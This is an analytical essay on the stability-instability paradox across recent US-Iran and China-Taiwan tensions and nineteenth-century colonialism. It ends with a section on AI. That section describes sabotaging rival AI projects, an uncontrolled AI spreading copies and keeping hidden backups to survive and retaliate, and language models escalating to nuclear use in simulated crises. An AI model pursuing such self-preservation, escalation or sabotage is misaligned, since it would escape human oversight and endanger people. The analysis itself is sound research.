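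The United States and Iran have since fought a much longer war. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* reported that the war had lasted three and a half months and had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The two governments reached an initial deal that month. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive some sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

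The deal did not bring a stable peace. The United States attacked Iran on two days in July, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran war* (2026). In November the two countries were negotiating again, and President Donald Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). But The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue* describes continued attacks in the strait, an American blockade and a US government considering further strikes.

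These events weaken the extended paradox. It was supposed to explain why patrons hold back while their clients fight, but in 2026 one of the patrons, the United States, attacked Iran directly. Park could reply that the United States knew Russia would not risk a nuclear war for Iran. But the theory would then cover both patrons that stay out and patrons that attack, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against it. Iran's lack of nuclear weapons and of an ally that had promised to defend it may be enough to explain the attack.

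### Would China have the same shield over Taiwan?

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people. China claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, but still sells it weapons and deliberately leaves open whether American forces would defend it. As in Ukraine, a nuclear power wants to change the status of a neighbour that the United States supports but has not promised to defend.

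Maeda expects a Chinese nuclear shield to work less well than Russia's. China had about 500 nuclear warheads in early 2024, while Russia and the United States had more than 5,000 each. China also has few of the tactical nuclear weapons that let Russia threaten a limited nuclear strike, and it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

A bigger difference is that the United States might not be able to help Taiwan without fighting. Ukraine's supporters could send weapons by road and rail. China would probably blockade Taiwan, and Maeda doubts that the island could hold out indefinitely on its own. An American president might soon have to choose between fighting China and letting Taiwan fall. Uncertainty about that choice should make Chinese leaders more cautious about invading, but if they did invade, a direct war between nuclear powers would be more likely than it was in Ukraine.

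The American defence department estimated in December 2024 that China had 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has built about 300 new missile silos, and its submarines carry missiles that can reach the American mainland. On Snyder's reasoning, as China becomes surer that it could retaliate, both countries will have less reason to fear that a limited war would lead to a first strike.

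But mutual vulnerability can free China to attack Taiwan only if American nuclear threats were holding it back. The United States did threaten China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, over islands in the Taiwan Strait. For decades afterwards, China also lacked the ships and aircraft to invade Taiwan against American opposition. Its naval buildup may therefore have done more than its new warheads to make an invasion possible.

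### Are wars at sea easier to start?

In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) conclude that China and the United States are more likely to fight a limited conventional war in East Asian waters than the Cold War superpowers were to fight one on land in Europe. They add that such a war could escalate to a limited nuclear war. Geography and precision weapons make the region different from Cold War Europe.

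In *Another Long Peace?* (The National Interest, 2018), Tunsjø argues from geography. Neither side in Cold War Europe could count on a small war staying small, but China and the United States have an ocean between them. Tunsjø thinks it almost inconceivable that Chinese leaders would risk nuclear war over the loss of some ships. The United States has also relied on its stronger navy in the region rather than on a doctrine like massive retaliation. Leaders on both sides might therefore expect a naval war to stay conventional, and so be more willing to start one.

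Limits are also harder to mark at sea. American and Soviet troops in Germany stayed on their own sides of a clear border, but Chinese and American warships regularly operate in the same waters. China presses its claims in small steps, often with coast guard vessels and a maritime militia, and no single step seems worth a war. The United States has treaties with Japan and the Philippines, but its commitments vary across the reefs and islands they dispute with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such differences create mismatched expectations and raise the risk of miscalculation.

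Precision weapons make limited attacks more useful. An accurate missile with a conventional warhead can sink a warship or close a runway, which once might have taken a large raid or a nuclear weapon. But both sides' ships and airfields are exposed to such missiles, so each side has a reason to fire first. A nuclear attack on a fleet far from land would kill few civilians, and leaders might persuade themselves that it could stay limited too.

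The argument assumes that leaders trust the line between conventional and nuclear war to hold, and that the lines at sea are unclear. Both can be true, because the use of a nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, but it is hard to say which manoeuvre by a coast guard ship counts as an attack. Fighting could start through confusion over small incidents and continue because both sides trusted that it would stay conventional.

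The naval scholar Ian Bowers draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same geography. In 2018 Bowers examined clashes at sea during the Cold War and around the Korean Peninsula and found that they rarely led to sustained escalation. Leaders generally did not want a naval incident to upset the balance on land. It can be hard to tell who attacked, especially if a submarine was involved, and bringing more ships to the area takes time. Warships are also expensive and slow to replace, so governments are reluctant to risk them.

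Bowers and Tunsjø disagree less than they seem to. *Conflict Scenarios between the United States and China at Sea* (2023), from the South Korean maritime institute KIMS, combines their views in its foreword, which describes conflicts at sea as limited but more frequent than those on land. The paradox predicts that leaders will accept more clashes at sea if they know these are easy to contain. Bowers's evidence suggests that the usual result would be many small incidents and few wars.

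There is less reason for reassurance about Taiwan. Most naval incidents stay small partly because nothing vital depends on them, but an invasion of Taiwan would decide who governs 23 million people. It would also involve targets on land, and American forces might attack missile bases in China, some of which house both conventional and nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and about half of its units reportedly have a nuclear mission. As the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has warned, Chinese leaders could mistake an attack on conventional missiles for an attempt to destroy their nuclear force.

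### Trouble at the centre, calm at the edges

Tunsjø argues in The National Interest that the central disputes in East Asia are unsettled and will keep China and the United States too busy for many proxy wars elsewhere. In the Cold War, the usual example of mutual deterrence pushing conflict outward, the superpowers competed in the Third World after Europe had settled into two blocs. They also had more opportunities to do so, because the end of the European empires created dozens of new states to compete over, and nothing similar is happening now.

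If Tunsjø is right, mutual deterrence sends conflict to distant countries only when the rivals' main dispute is already frozen and there are weak or divided states elsewhere to compete for. But this argument has the same weakness as the substitution claim, because both assume that the total amount of rivalry is fixed and can grow in one place only by shrinking in another. A tense standoff over Taiwan could just as well make each government more eager to weaken the other elsewhere.

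The evidence since 2018 is mixed. China and the United States have not armed opposite sides in a string of civil wars, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. But the United States has supplied Ukraine's army, while Chinese companies have sold Russia electronics and machine tools that it needs to make weapons. Fewer proxy wars elsewhere would also be little comfort to people in Taiwan, who might be most of the victims of a limited war between China and the United States.

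### How small conflicts can unsettle the nuclear balance

Snyder warned that a small war that went badly could make a stable nuclear balance unstable. Kurita describes how each side's preparations for the next small conflict could have the same effect in peacetime, but more slowly.

A challenger first uses its nuclear weapons as cover for raids or proxy attacks. The defender then looks for ways to hit back that stay below the nuclear threshold. It buys suitable weapons, writes plans for a limited war and announces that such a war is possible. This leaves the challenger with less protection, so to restore it the challenger tries to show that it would use nuclear weapons earlier, often by acquiring short-range ones. Each government may think it is only strengthening deterrence, while the other sees preparations for attack.

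India and Pakistan have followed this pattern fairly closely. After India developed its Cold Start plans for quick invasions, Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, in 2011. Russia also lowered its nuclear threshold in November 2024, just as the United States let Ukraine fire long-range missiles into Russia. But Russia inherited its tactical nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, so the pattern cannot explain why it has them.

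The immediate danger is a limited nuclear strike, but Kurita gives three reasons why the top level could become less stable too.

- **Ambiguous weapons.** An accurate short-range missile meant for a limited strike may also be able to destroy part of the enemy's retaliatory force, especially if the two countries share a border. The enemy may respond by building more weapons.
- **Deliberate risk.** A state that cannot win a limited nuclear war may use the danger of losing control as its threat. This works only if a panicked first strike remains possible, so the state has a reason to keep the balance somewhat unstable.
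- **Escape from mutual vulnerability.** A defender with a much larger arsenal may try to become able to destroy the challenger's weapons before they can be used. The challenger may then prepare to launch them at the first warning.

Kurita derived this cycle from theory and presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It is also designed for challengers with weaker armies, but China could become the stronger side in a conventional war near its own coast. The United States might then be the one to threaten early nuclear use, as it did to defend West Germany.

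Kurita thinks defenders may be able to avoid the cycle by answering small provocations with equally small measures that still penalize the provoker. For example, a coast guard could confront another coast guard without bringing either navy closer to war. Some provocations would probably continue even if this worked, but they would be fewer or milder. Such measures might work around a disputed reef, but they could not break a blockade of Taiwan.

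## Does the nineteenth century show the same pattern, with peace in Europe and conquest overseas?

From Napoleon's defeat in 1815 until 1914, Europe's great powers (at first Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia) fought no general war. Over the same century they conquered much of Asia and nearly all of Africa. Applied to this period, the substitution claim is that the powers turned to conquest overseas because they could no longer easily expand against one another in Europe, while the people they conquered had no means of retaliating against London or Paris.

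Europe was more peaceful in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, puts battlefield deaths in European wars at about 1,858,000 from 1715 to 1792 and 635,000 from 1815 to 1914. Adjusted for the longer second period and a population that had almost doubled, the yearly death rate fell to between a seventh and an eighth of its earlier level. Schroeder warns that such figures are rough, and the comparison leaves out both the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. The great powers still fought five wars with one another in the middle of the century, which Schroeder describes in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* as fairly short and limited.

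Death tolls from European wars exclude people killed in colonial conquests. Hundreds of thousands of Algerians died from fighting, hunger and disease during the French conquest that began in 1830. German forces killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people in South West Africa between 1904 and 1908, when Germany had not fought a war in Europe for more than thirty years.

### No peace beyond the line

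In the sixteenth century, European governments separated distant violence from peace at home more openly, using "lines of amity" to mark the area in which a peace treaty applied. Mattingly's *No Peace beyond what Line?* (2009) starts from an account by the historian James Williamson, who complained that people quote the phrase "no peace beyond the line" without explaining which line they mean. In Williamson's account, the French and Spanish negotiators who made peace at Cateau-Cambrésis in 1559 verbally agreed on two lines, the Tropic of Cancer and the meridian through Ferro in the Canary Islands. The treaty was binding only on the European side of both, so a French captain could plunder a Spanish ship in the Caribbean without ending the peace between Paris and Madrid.

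The two governments had in effect agreed to create a periphery. In one respect, their arrangement resembles the Cold War more closely than the nineteenth century does. The rivals attacked each other in distant places while officially at peace, as Soviet and American pilots did over Korea.

By the eighteenth century the separation had broken down. Wars in North America, the West Indies and India spread to Europe, and European wars spread to the colonies. Schroeder notes that two British leaders, Robert Walpole in 1739–40 and the Duke of Newcastle in 1754–56, tried and failed to keep European and colonial conflicts apart. In Newcastle's case, a quarrel between British and French colonists in the Ohio valley grew into the Seven Years' War, which reached Germany, the Caribbean and India.

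### How the Vienna settlement fenced Europe off

The Napoleonic Wars were partly about colonies and control of the sea. But at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, where the powers settled Europe's borders, Britain kept these subjects out of the negotiations. It refused to discuss maritime law, and it rejected Russian or allied mediation in its war with the United States. It returned many of the colonies it had taken, but would not trade them for French agreement to peace terms in Europe. Its allies accepted this, and then so did France and the Netherlands. The only overseas question the congress discussed was the slave trade.

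Schroeder, borrowing a phrase from the historian Gustav Adolph Rein, describes Europe as "fenced off" from the rest of the world. Britain and France later quarrelled over Tahiti, Madagascar and Algeria without coming close to war, and in Europe they could still cooperate over Belgium and Greece. The British and the Dutch stayed friends in Europe while competing in south-east Asia.

Colonial rivalries stayed separate from European politics partly because Britain made its supremacy at sea tolerable to others. As Britain moved towards free trade, it let foreigners do business in its colonies, and its navy guarded sea lanes that everyone used. For most of the century, Britain did not seriously obstruct French or Dutch expansion. Schroeder concludes that the way Britain ran its empire did much to make the European system work.

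This claim differs from the diversion logic. Fencing Europe off from colonial quarrels keeps them from starting wars there, but it need not push European ambitions outward. Schroeder's argument even suggests some causation in the opposite direction, since the powers' tolerance of one another's conquests helped them stay at peace. Schroeder comes closest to diversion in a remark that the rival alliances of the 1890s mainly blocked each other in Europe and served as bases for competing elsewhere in the world.

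### Dividing Africa at Berlin

Besides tolerating each other's conquests, rivals could agree on how to make them. Between November 1884 and February 1885, representatives of fourteen states met in Berlin at the invitation of the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. They consulted no Africans. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, the representatives wanted rules for claiming African territory that would avoid violent conflict among the colonial powers.

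The conference produced a treaty, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*, which set out a procedure for claiming new land on the African coast. The conference drew no borders in Africa, though it is often remembered for doing so. Under the treaty, a power that took new land on the coast had to notify the other signatories, so that they could make any claims of their own. It then had to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and free trade. If a serious dispute arose over the Congo basin, the powers had to try mediation before going to war.

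The requirement of "effective occupation" made it harder to claim a coast by planting a flag. The German Federal Foreign Office argues that the rule pushed colonial rule from the coast deep into the interior, although the treaty's wording applies only to coasts. The encyclopedia article *Berlin Conference* explains that Britain feared the other powers would apply the rule to all its claims. The delegations also negotiated in pairs alongside the formal sessions, and most borders were settled later through more negotiations of this kind.

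The powers compensated one another at the expense of people who were not represented in the negotiations. The Congo basin went to King Leopold II of Belgium as his private property, with free trade for everyone, an arrangement that kept it out of the hands of any great power. The treaty bound whoever ruled there to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", but Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who resisted. Estimates of the resulting fall in population range from about one million to more than ten million, because nobody had counted the inhabitants beforehand.

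No two great powers were on the verge of war over the Congo in 1884. The Berlin Conference therefore shows that rivals found it convenient to divide other people's land, but not that they would otherwise have fought each other for it.

### How close is the likeness?

| | Europe, 1815–1914 | The nuclear superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| **What restrained the rivals** | Treaties, conferences and the memory of a long war | Fear of destruction |
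| **How they used force outside** | Mostly by conquering and ruling directly | Mostly by arming or advising local forces, sometimes with their own troops |
| **What they did with the periphery** | Often divided it | Mostly contested it |
| **Whether distant quarrels came back** | Yes, increasingly after 1880 | Yes, most dangerously over Cuba |
| **What protected outsiders** | Being useful as a buffer, or having a strong army | A firm guarantee, or sometimes a rival patron |

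Schroeder credits the European peace to the system of treaties and consultation, which gave every great power recognized rights and a reason to respect those of others. War-weariness alone doesn't explain the peace. Schroeder points out that earlier wars had been almost as exhausting, and that the mood of 1815 did not survive the revolutions of 1848. Those revolutions brought fighting to much of central and southern Europe, yet they ended without a war between great powers, a changed international border or a broken treaty.

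No government in 1815 could threaten another with annihilation, so Snyder's mechanism cannot have been at work, and the nineteenth century can test only the claim that conflict moves to other people's countries. European powers could also still gain by fighting each other. Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and became the core of a united Germany through these wars. No nuclear state has tried anything similar against another.

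By the late nineteenth century, European armies could usually beat local ones easily, so the colonial powers had less need for proxies than the superpowers later did. In Brussels in 1890, they agreed to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. Ethiopia benefited when they competed instead. It bought rifles from several of them, including France and Russia, and in 1896 it destroyed an Italian army at Adwa and kept its independence. The superpowers, by contrast, armed local forces on a huge scale, and each lost a war to fighters whom the other had armed.

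Quarrels over distant territory also affected relations within Europe. France seized Tunis in 1881, although Italy wanted it. According to *A Popular History of The Great War*, Italian annoyance helped Bismarck draw Italy into an alliance with Germany and Austria the following year. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and two crises over Morocco then pushed them together against Germany. In 1911 Italy attacked Ottoman Libya, which encouraged the Balkan states to attack the weakened Ottoman Empire a year later.

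1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia, examines at length whether such rivalries led to the First World War. The quarrel that set off the war concerned Serbia, which had been Ottoman territory in 1815 and so fell outside the guarantees of the Vienna settlement. The Austrian statesman Metternich thought of the Balkans as part of Asia. The war also spread to Africa. Although the Berlin treaty had offered neutrality to the Congo basin and its surroundings, British, Belgian and German forces fought across East Africa, and roughly 100,000 African porters died in British service.

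Small states inside Europe did much better than societies outside it. Schroeder calls these states "intermediary bodies", which kept the great powers apart and gave them something to manage together. In the 1830s the powers created an independent, neutral Belgium and jointly guaranteed it. Fifty years later they handed the Congo to Belgium's king, with no such guarantee for the Congolese. Both decisions helped to keep the peace among the powers.

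The protection was imperfect even in Europe. Russia, Austria and Prussia kept Poland divided, and the wars of unification ended the independence of most of the smaller German and Italian states. Some countries outside Europe also survived as buffers, such as Siam, between British Burma and French Indochina. Austria's neutrality after 1955 rested on a similar interest. In each case the great powers cared more about keeping rivals from controlling the country than about controlling it themselves.

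### Did the peace cause the conquests?

Peace in Europe and conquest overseas often did not rise and fall together, though they should have if the peace drove the conquest. European expansion began in the early modern period, long before the peace of 1815, and the eighteenth century combined frequent war in Europe with conquest abroad. Britain laid the foundations of its territorial empire in India during its wars with France. In the first ten years after 1815, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their colonies on the American mainland, and the other continental monarchies made no serious effort to win them back. After 1945, western Europe was at peace again, and its governments gave up most of their empires within thirty years.

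Local and economic causes explain the timing of many conquests better. Lumen Learning's *German Imperalism* describes German businesses in West Africa, East Africa, Samoa and New Guinea in the 1850s and 1860s, before Germany was unified. Bismarck came to support colonies only by 1884, and even then he preferred to let chartered companies run them. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 after a nationalist revolt that threatened foreign creditors and the Suez Canal. Quinine, river steamers and better rifles also made the African interior easier to conquer. These changes came together in the late nineteenth century, two generations after the great powers first made peace.

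But peace in Europe could help cause conquest elsewhere without supplying the motive, because it freed soldiers and made distant campaigns less risky. By 1846 France had about 100,000 troops in Algeria. It could hardly have spared them during a European war, and it had to supply them across a sea that the British navy could have closed. Russia had been fighting in the Caucasus for decades when the Crimean War ended in 1856. It then concentrated its forces there, and by 1864 it had completed the conquest and driven hundreds of thousands of Circassians into the Ottoman Empire. Both campaigns had their own motives, but peace with the other powers made them easier to win.

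Bismarck's policy toward France is the best evidence of deliberate diversion. Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and Bismarck encouraged French expansion in Tunis and elsewhere, partly in the hope that France would think less about revenge. He had little interest in Africa for its own sake. In 1888 he told an explorer that his map of Africa lay in Europe, with Germany between Russia and France.

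It is much harder to show that the policy worked. France gained a large empire, but the nationalist Paul Déroulède reportedly complained to Jules Ferry, the prime minister most associated with the empire, that he had lost two sisters, meaning Alsace and Lorraine, and Ferry was offering him twenty servants. Ferry fell from power in 1885 after a setback in the war over northern Vietnam. France did not attack Germany in those years, but it was isolated and militarily weaker, so it might have kept the peace even without colonies to distract it.

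The nineteenth century therefore supports compensation most strongly, because the Berlin treaty records rivals agreeing on how to take other people's land. It also gives fair support to the permission claim, because peace in Europe freed troops and British tolerance made other countries' conquests safer. Bismarck's policy shows that at least one statesman believed in substitution.

The Cold War also supports permission more than substitution. Compensation fits it less well, because the superpowers largely respected each other's spheres in Europe but seldom agreed on how to divide Asia and Africa. Europe was at peace in both periods while there was terrible violence elsewhere, but no one can show that the violence would have stayed in Europe if either peace had failed. When the nineteenth-century peace did fail, in 1914, Africans had to fight as well.

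## Could AI systems deter one another?

Human leaders made the decisions in the conflicts described so far. Artificial intelligence (AI) could become part of such conflicts in three ways. States could deter one another from building very powerful AI, or they could use AI in the weapons and warning systems with which they deter one another. AI systems could also be the rivals themselves, with their own goals and the means to harm each other.

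By late 2026, only the AI-enabled weapons clearly existed. Johnson mentions a 2021 UN report that a Turkish drone had attacked people in Libya autonomously. Governments are more careful with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. Deterring a rival's AI project is still mainly a proposal, although those who proposed it believe such deterrence already exists. AI rivals with forces of their own exist only in theory and in simulations.

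### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built superintelligence might dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Rivals could escalate through increasingly severe attacks.

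| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Read developers' messages and hack their phones |
| **Covert sabotage** | Corrupt the training data or make chips fail, so that the finished model performs badly |
| **Open cyberattack** | Disable a datacenter's cooling or power supply, or delete code |
| **Physical attack** | Bomb a datacenter or its power plant |
| **Wider hostilities** | Attack many datacenters, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

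Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can protect a large project against all of this. A datacenter deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers or bribed employees could still get in. They conclude that MAIM is already the default between AI superpowers. There seems to be no public case of a government wrecking a rival's training run or giving up its own project for fear of sabotage. But covert attacks may never become public, and successful deterrence leaves little evidence, so the lack of known cases doesn't settle whether they are right.

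In a stable nuclear balance, each side's society is vulnerable to attack but its weapons are protected. MAIM instead requires the AI projects themselves to stay vulnerable, like the American bombers that worried Wohlstetter, and vulnerable forces tempt an enemy to strike early.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts a similar contrast into mathematics. Let V be the gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π its chance of success, D the damage if it fails and I the up-front cost. Striking first is worthwhile only if

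V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose D is 10,000 and I is 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, a gain of about 1,200 is enough to justify it. If the chance is 10%, the gain has to exceed 91,000. Secure retaliatory forces keep the chance of success low, so each side can safely wait. The paper argues that the sides can't safely wait in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work. It assumes that the winner would dominate everyone else completely, so the loser could not retaliate.

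That assumption may well be wrong. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the winner would also have to make the expected harm from retaliation bearable, which is technically very difficult. If missile submarines could still deter a state with far better AI, its rivals would have less reason to attack its datacenters.

MAIM also requires everyone to know what is forbidden. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that states will meet this and other requirements of deterrence. Red lines would have to be clear, well communicated and possible to monitor. A red line might forbid training a model with a certain advanced level of hacking ability, but developers may learn what a model can do only after training it. A satellite photograph of a datacenter doesn't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

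Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the key governments already believe in it. They expect MAIM to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will change what a dangerous project needs.

Backups also make sabotage less effective. Developers can keep copies of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so deleting one set may set them back only a few days. Sabotage does more lasting damage if it destroys scarce chips, or if it corrupts a model so slowly that the backups are corrupt too. Once a model is finished, its owner may need only one surviving copy and enough chips to run it.

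### Would the sabotage ever stop?

The stability-instability paradox predicts frequent sabotage on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Two nuclear powers are unlikely to go to war over a failed AI training run, so causing one by hacking carries little risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at such attacks so that they don't have to resort to bombing. They note that some attacks leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble, and that training is unpredictable enough to hide them. These conditions are close to ideal for the permission claim, that mutual deterrence permits lower-level conflict.

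Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to larger attacks. A state that feared an American superintelligence might think it could destroy enough datacenters and chip factories in a limited attack without starting an all-out war. They argue that having non-nuclear ways to attack could therefore make a preemptive strike more likely.

Constant sabotage would undermine the deterrent. A threat works only if the other side can avoid harm by complying. If a government respected the red lines and its AI projects still kept failing, it would gain nothing from restraint and might try to hide its work or finish sooner. It might also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Inspections could protect ordinary AI services at declared sites, but they would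 do little to stop a government that benefits from slowing everything its rival builds.

Iran offers a rough precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The attack neither started a war nor ended Iran's nuclear programme. In 2025, after years of limited sabotage, Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, however, so its case is weak evidence of what the United States and China would risk.

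### Johnson's wars over Taiwan

Even if no state ever attacked another's AI projects, AI could change how a small war develops. Johnson uses two fictional wars set in 2030 to challenge the red-line model, in which both sides trust that a small war will stay small. Johnson argues that the nuclear stalemate's supposed limit on escalation is illusory, because AI leaves less time to think and adds new ways to misunderstand the enemy.

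In the first story, China and the United States have each rushed an AI adviser into service. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. False information spreads online, hackers attack American and Taiwanese military networks, and Chinese nuclear missile launchers start to move. The American adviser recommends a show of force at 7:20, and five minutes later the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese adviser warns of an American strike and recommends attacking first with conventional weapons. China's military leaders agree at 7:50. At 7:55 the American adviser recommends a limited nuclear response, and the exchange that follows kills millions of people.

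Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and people authorize the main attacks. A promise to keep humans in control would therefore not have prevented this war. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned of automation bias, in which people in a crisis defer to a machine instead of using their own judgement.

The second story begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones, out of contact with its controllers, attacks an American aircraft carrier. The United States responds by bombing a naval base on Hainan that also houses China's nuclear submarines. China thinks the United States is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks American bases in Japan and Guam while exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii to disable electronics. Each government intends its actions as a measured signal but cannot get the other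 to understand them that way.

Such stories can show how a series of understandable decisions might end in nuclear war, but not how likely this is, because the author chooses every step. Johnson presents them as illustrations rather than predictions and acknowledges that such fiction relies on hypotheses nobody can falsify. The first story also assumes that both countries have put AI into their nuclear command networks. A footnote allows for a different ending in which commanders gain time to think and avoid the disaster.

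The red-line model requires only that leaders trust the cap, so an illusory cap would not refute it. Johnson thinks the stories support the brinkmanship model instead. The first story partly fits that model, because the American adviser recommends a show of force to deter China and then a nuclear strike to make it halt its offensive. But both governments also act within minutes on warnings from machines, and that danger would exist even if neither side were trying to exploit the fear of escalation.

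Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to have mixed effects. Used well, it could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. They think countries are more likely to accept risky automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate. AI might increase that fear by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile missiles. By Snyder's reasoning, this fear would make rivals more reluctant to start a small war, but more likely to use nuclear weapons in a hurry if one broke out.

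### What would AI rivals need?

If two AI systems were themselves the rivals, each controlling computers, money and some means of attack, deterrence between them would require roughly the same conditions as deterrence between states. But AI systems can be copied, and they think much faster than people do.

Each system would need something to lose. Deleting one copy is a weak threat if others are running elsewhere, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an uncontrolled AI spreading copies of itself across scattered datacenters. But even a system indifferent to its own survival would have goals, so a rival could threaten to seize its chips or undo what it was trying to achieve. The threatened harm would also have to come within the period the system cared about. Retaliation on Saturday would not deter a system that cared only about finishing a task by Friday.

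Each AI system would also need a way to retaliate after an attack. Hidden backups could serve the same purpose as submarines, since an enemy would struggle to destroy them all at once. But a stored copy can't retaliate without chips, electricity and access to weapons. Identical copies also have the same flaws, so one successful hack might disable them all. If both systems' backups and weapons were secure, each would be vulnerable to retaliation by the other. By Snyder's argument, neither would then have much reason to fear that a small attack would lead to an all-out one.

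Retaliation also has to hit the right target. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, so an attack that looks like one system's work might come from a thief's copy. This would make deniable attacks more tempting and mistaken retaliation more likely. Inspecting a system's code could show what it can do, but not who launched a particular copy.

Inspectable code might be most useful for making limits known. In principle, one program could read another's code and work out how it would respond to an attack, whereas diplomats cannot inspect a president's intentions this way. Current models don't allow this, because their behaviour depends on enormous numbers of weights that people cannot simply read. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that methods for reverse-engineering models do not yet provide conclusive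 evidence. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task because, under a Cold War treaty, they could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from an outwardly identical permitted one. An AI inspector would also have to confirm that the code it read was the code running, and that no other copy had different instructions.

Finally, the rivals would have to keep a small fight under control. Faster fighting would give people less time to stop it, but AI systems could also negotiate faster. Schram's formula for the risk of accidental nuclear escalation gives a rough way to compare these effects. In Schram's example, a war between evenly matched sides has a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If everything happens ten times faster, including accidents and the end of the war, the chance is still 9%. If accidents happen ten times faster but the war takes just as long to end, it rises to 50%. The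 risk therefore rises if the fighting speeds up more than the means of ending it, which might happen if the AI systems had to wait for human approval to stop.

### Could they bargain instead?

Fighting is wasteful, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to a fight. Suppose two AI systems compete for the same computing resources, worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth an average of 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both.

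James Fearon used this argument in 1995 to ask why states fight at all. His answers included that they disagree about who would win and that they struggle to trust each other to keep a deal. Jesse Clifton explored whether AI could overcome such obstacles in a 2020 research agenda on conflict between AI systems, as did Lewis Hammond and colleagues in a 2025 report on risks from interacting AI systems. Two programs might show each other reliable evidence of their strength, then bind themselves to an agreement in code. For example, each could contain an instruction to share the resources if the other's code contained the same instruction.

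A shift in power can ruin the deal. Suppose one system will have a 90% chance of winning a fight next year. Fighting would then be worth 70 to it, so its rival could expect at most 30 from any later agreement, and probably less. Unless the system gaining power can bind itself now, the rival may prefer to fight while it still has an even chance.

Patell and Guest describe this problem for states, and another they call type shift, in which a government's intentions change after it makes a promise. AI systems might be particularly prone to type shift, since a developer can retrain or replace a model. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could make its promises more believable by ensuring that it would be worse off if it broke them, or by giving up the ability to break them. The United States could, for instance, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI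 models. They think such promises would be hard to believe if the country making them was certain to gain an overwhelming advantage, but more useful if its rivals were unsure whether it would.

Commitments can also cause conflict. Each system might hurry to commit to taking 65 of the 100, expecting the other to settle for 35 because fighting is worth only 30. If both did so before noticing the other's commitment, they would have to fight. Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make commitments can also help with extortion by making threats more believable. A system that opens its code to inspection may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can attack.

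*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores a partial defence against extortion. The owner gives an AI agent an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless token. The agent treats a threat to the token as seriously as a threat to the owner's money. This gives an extortionist reason to threaten the token, and nothing of value is lost if the threat is carried out. The defence works only if extortionists believe that the agent cares about the token and if the extra goal doesn't otherwise affect the agent's behaviour.

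### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The closest thing to experimental evidence comes from having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) tested five models this way. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

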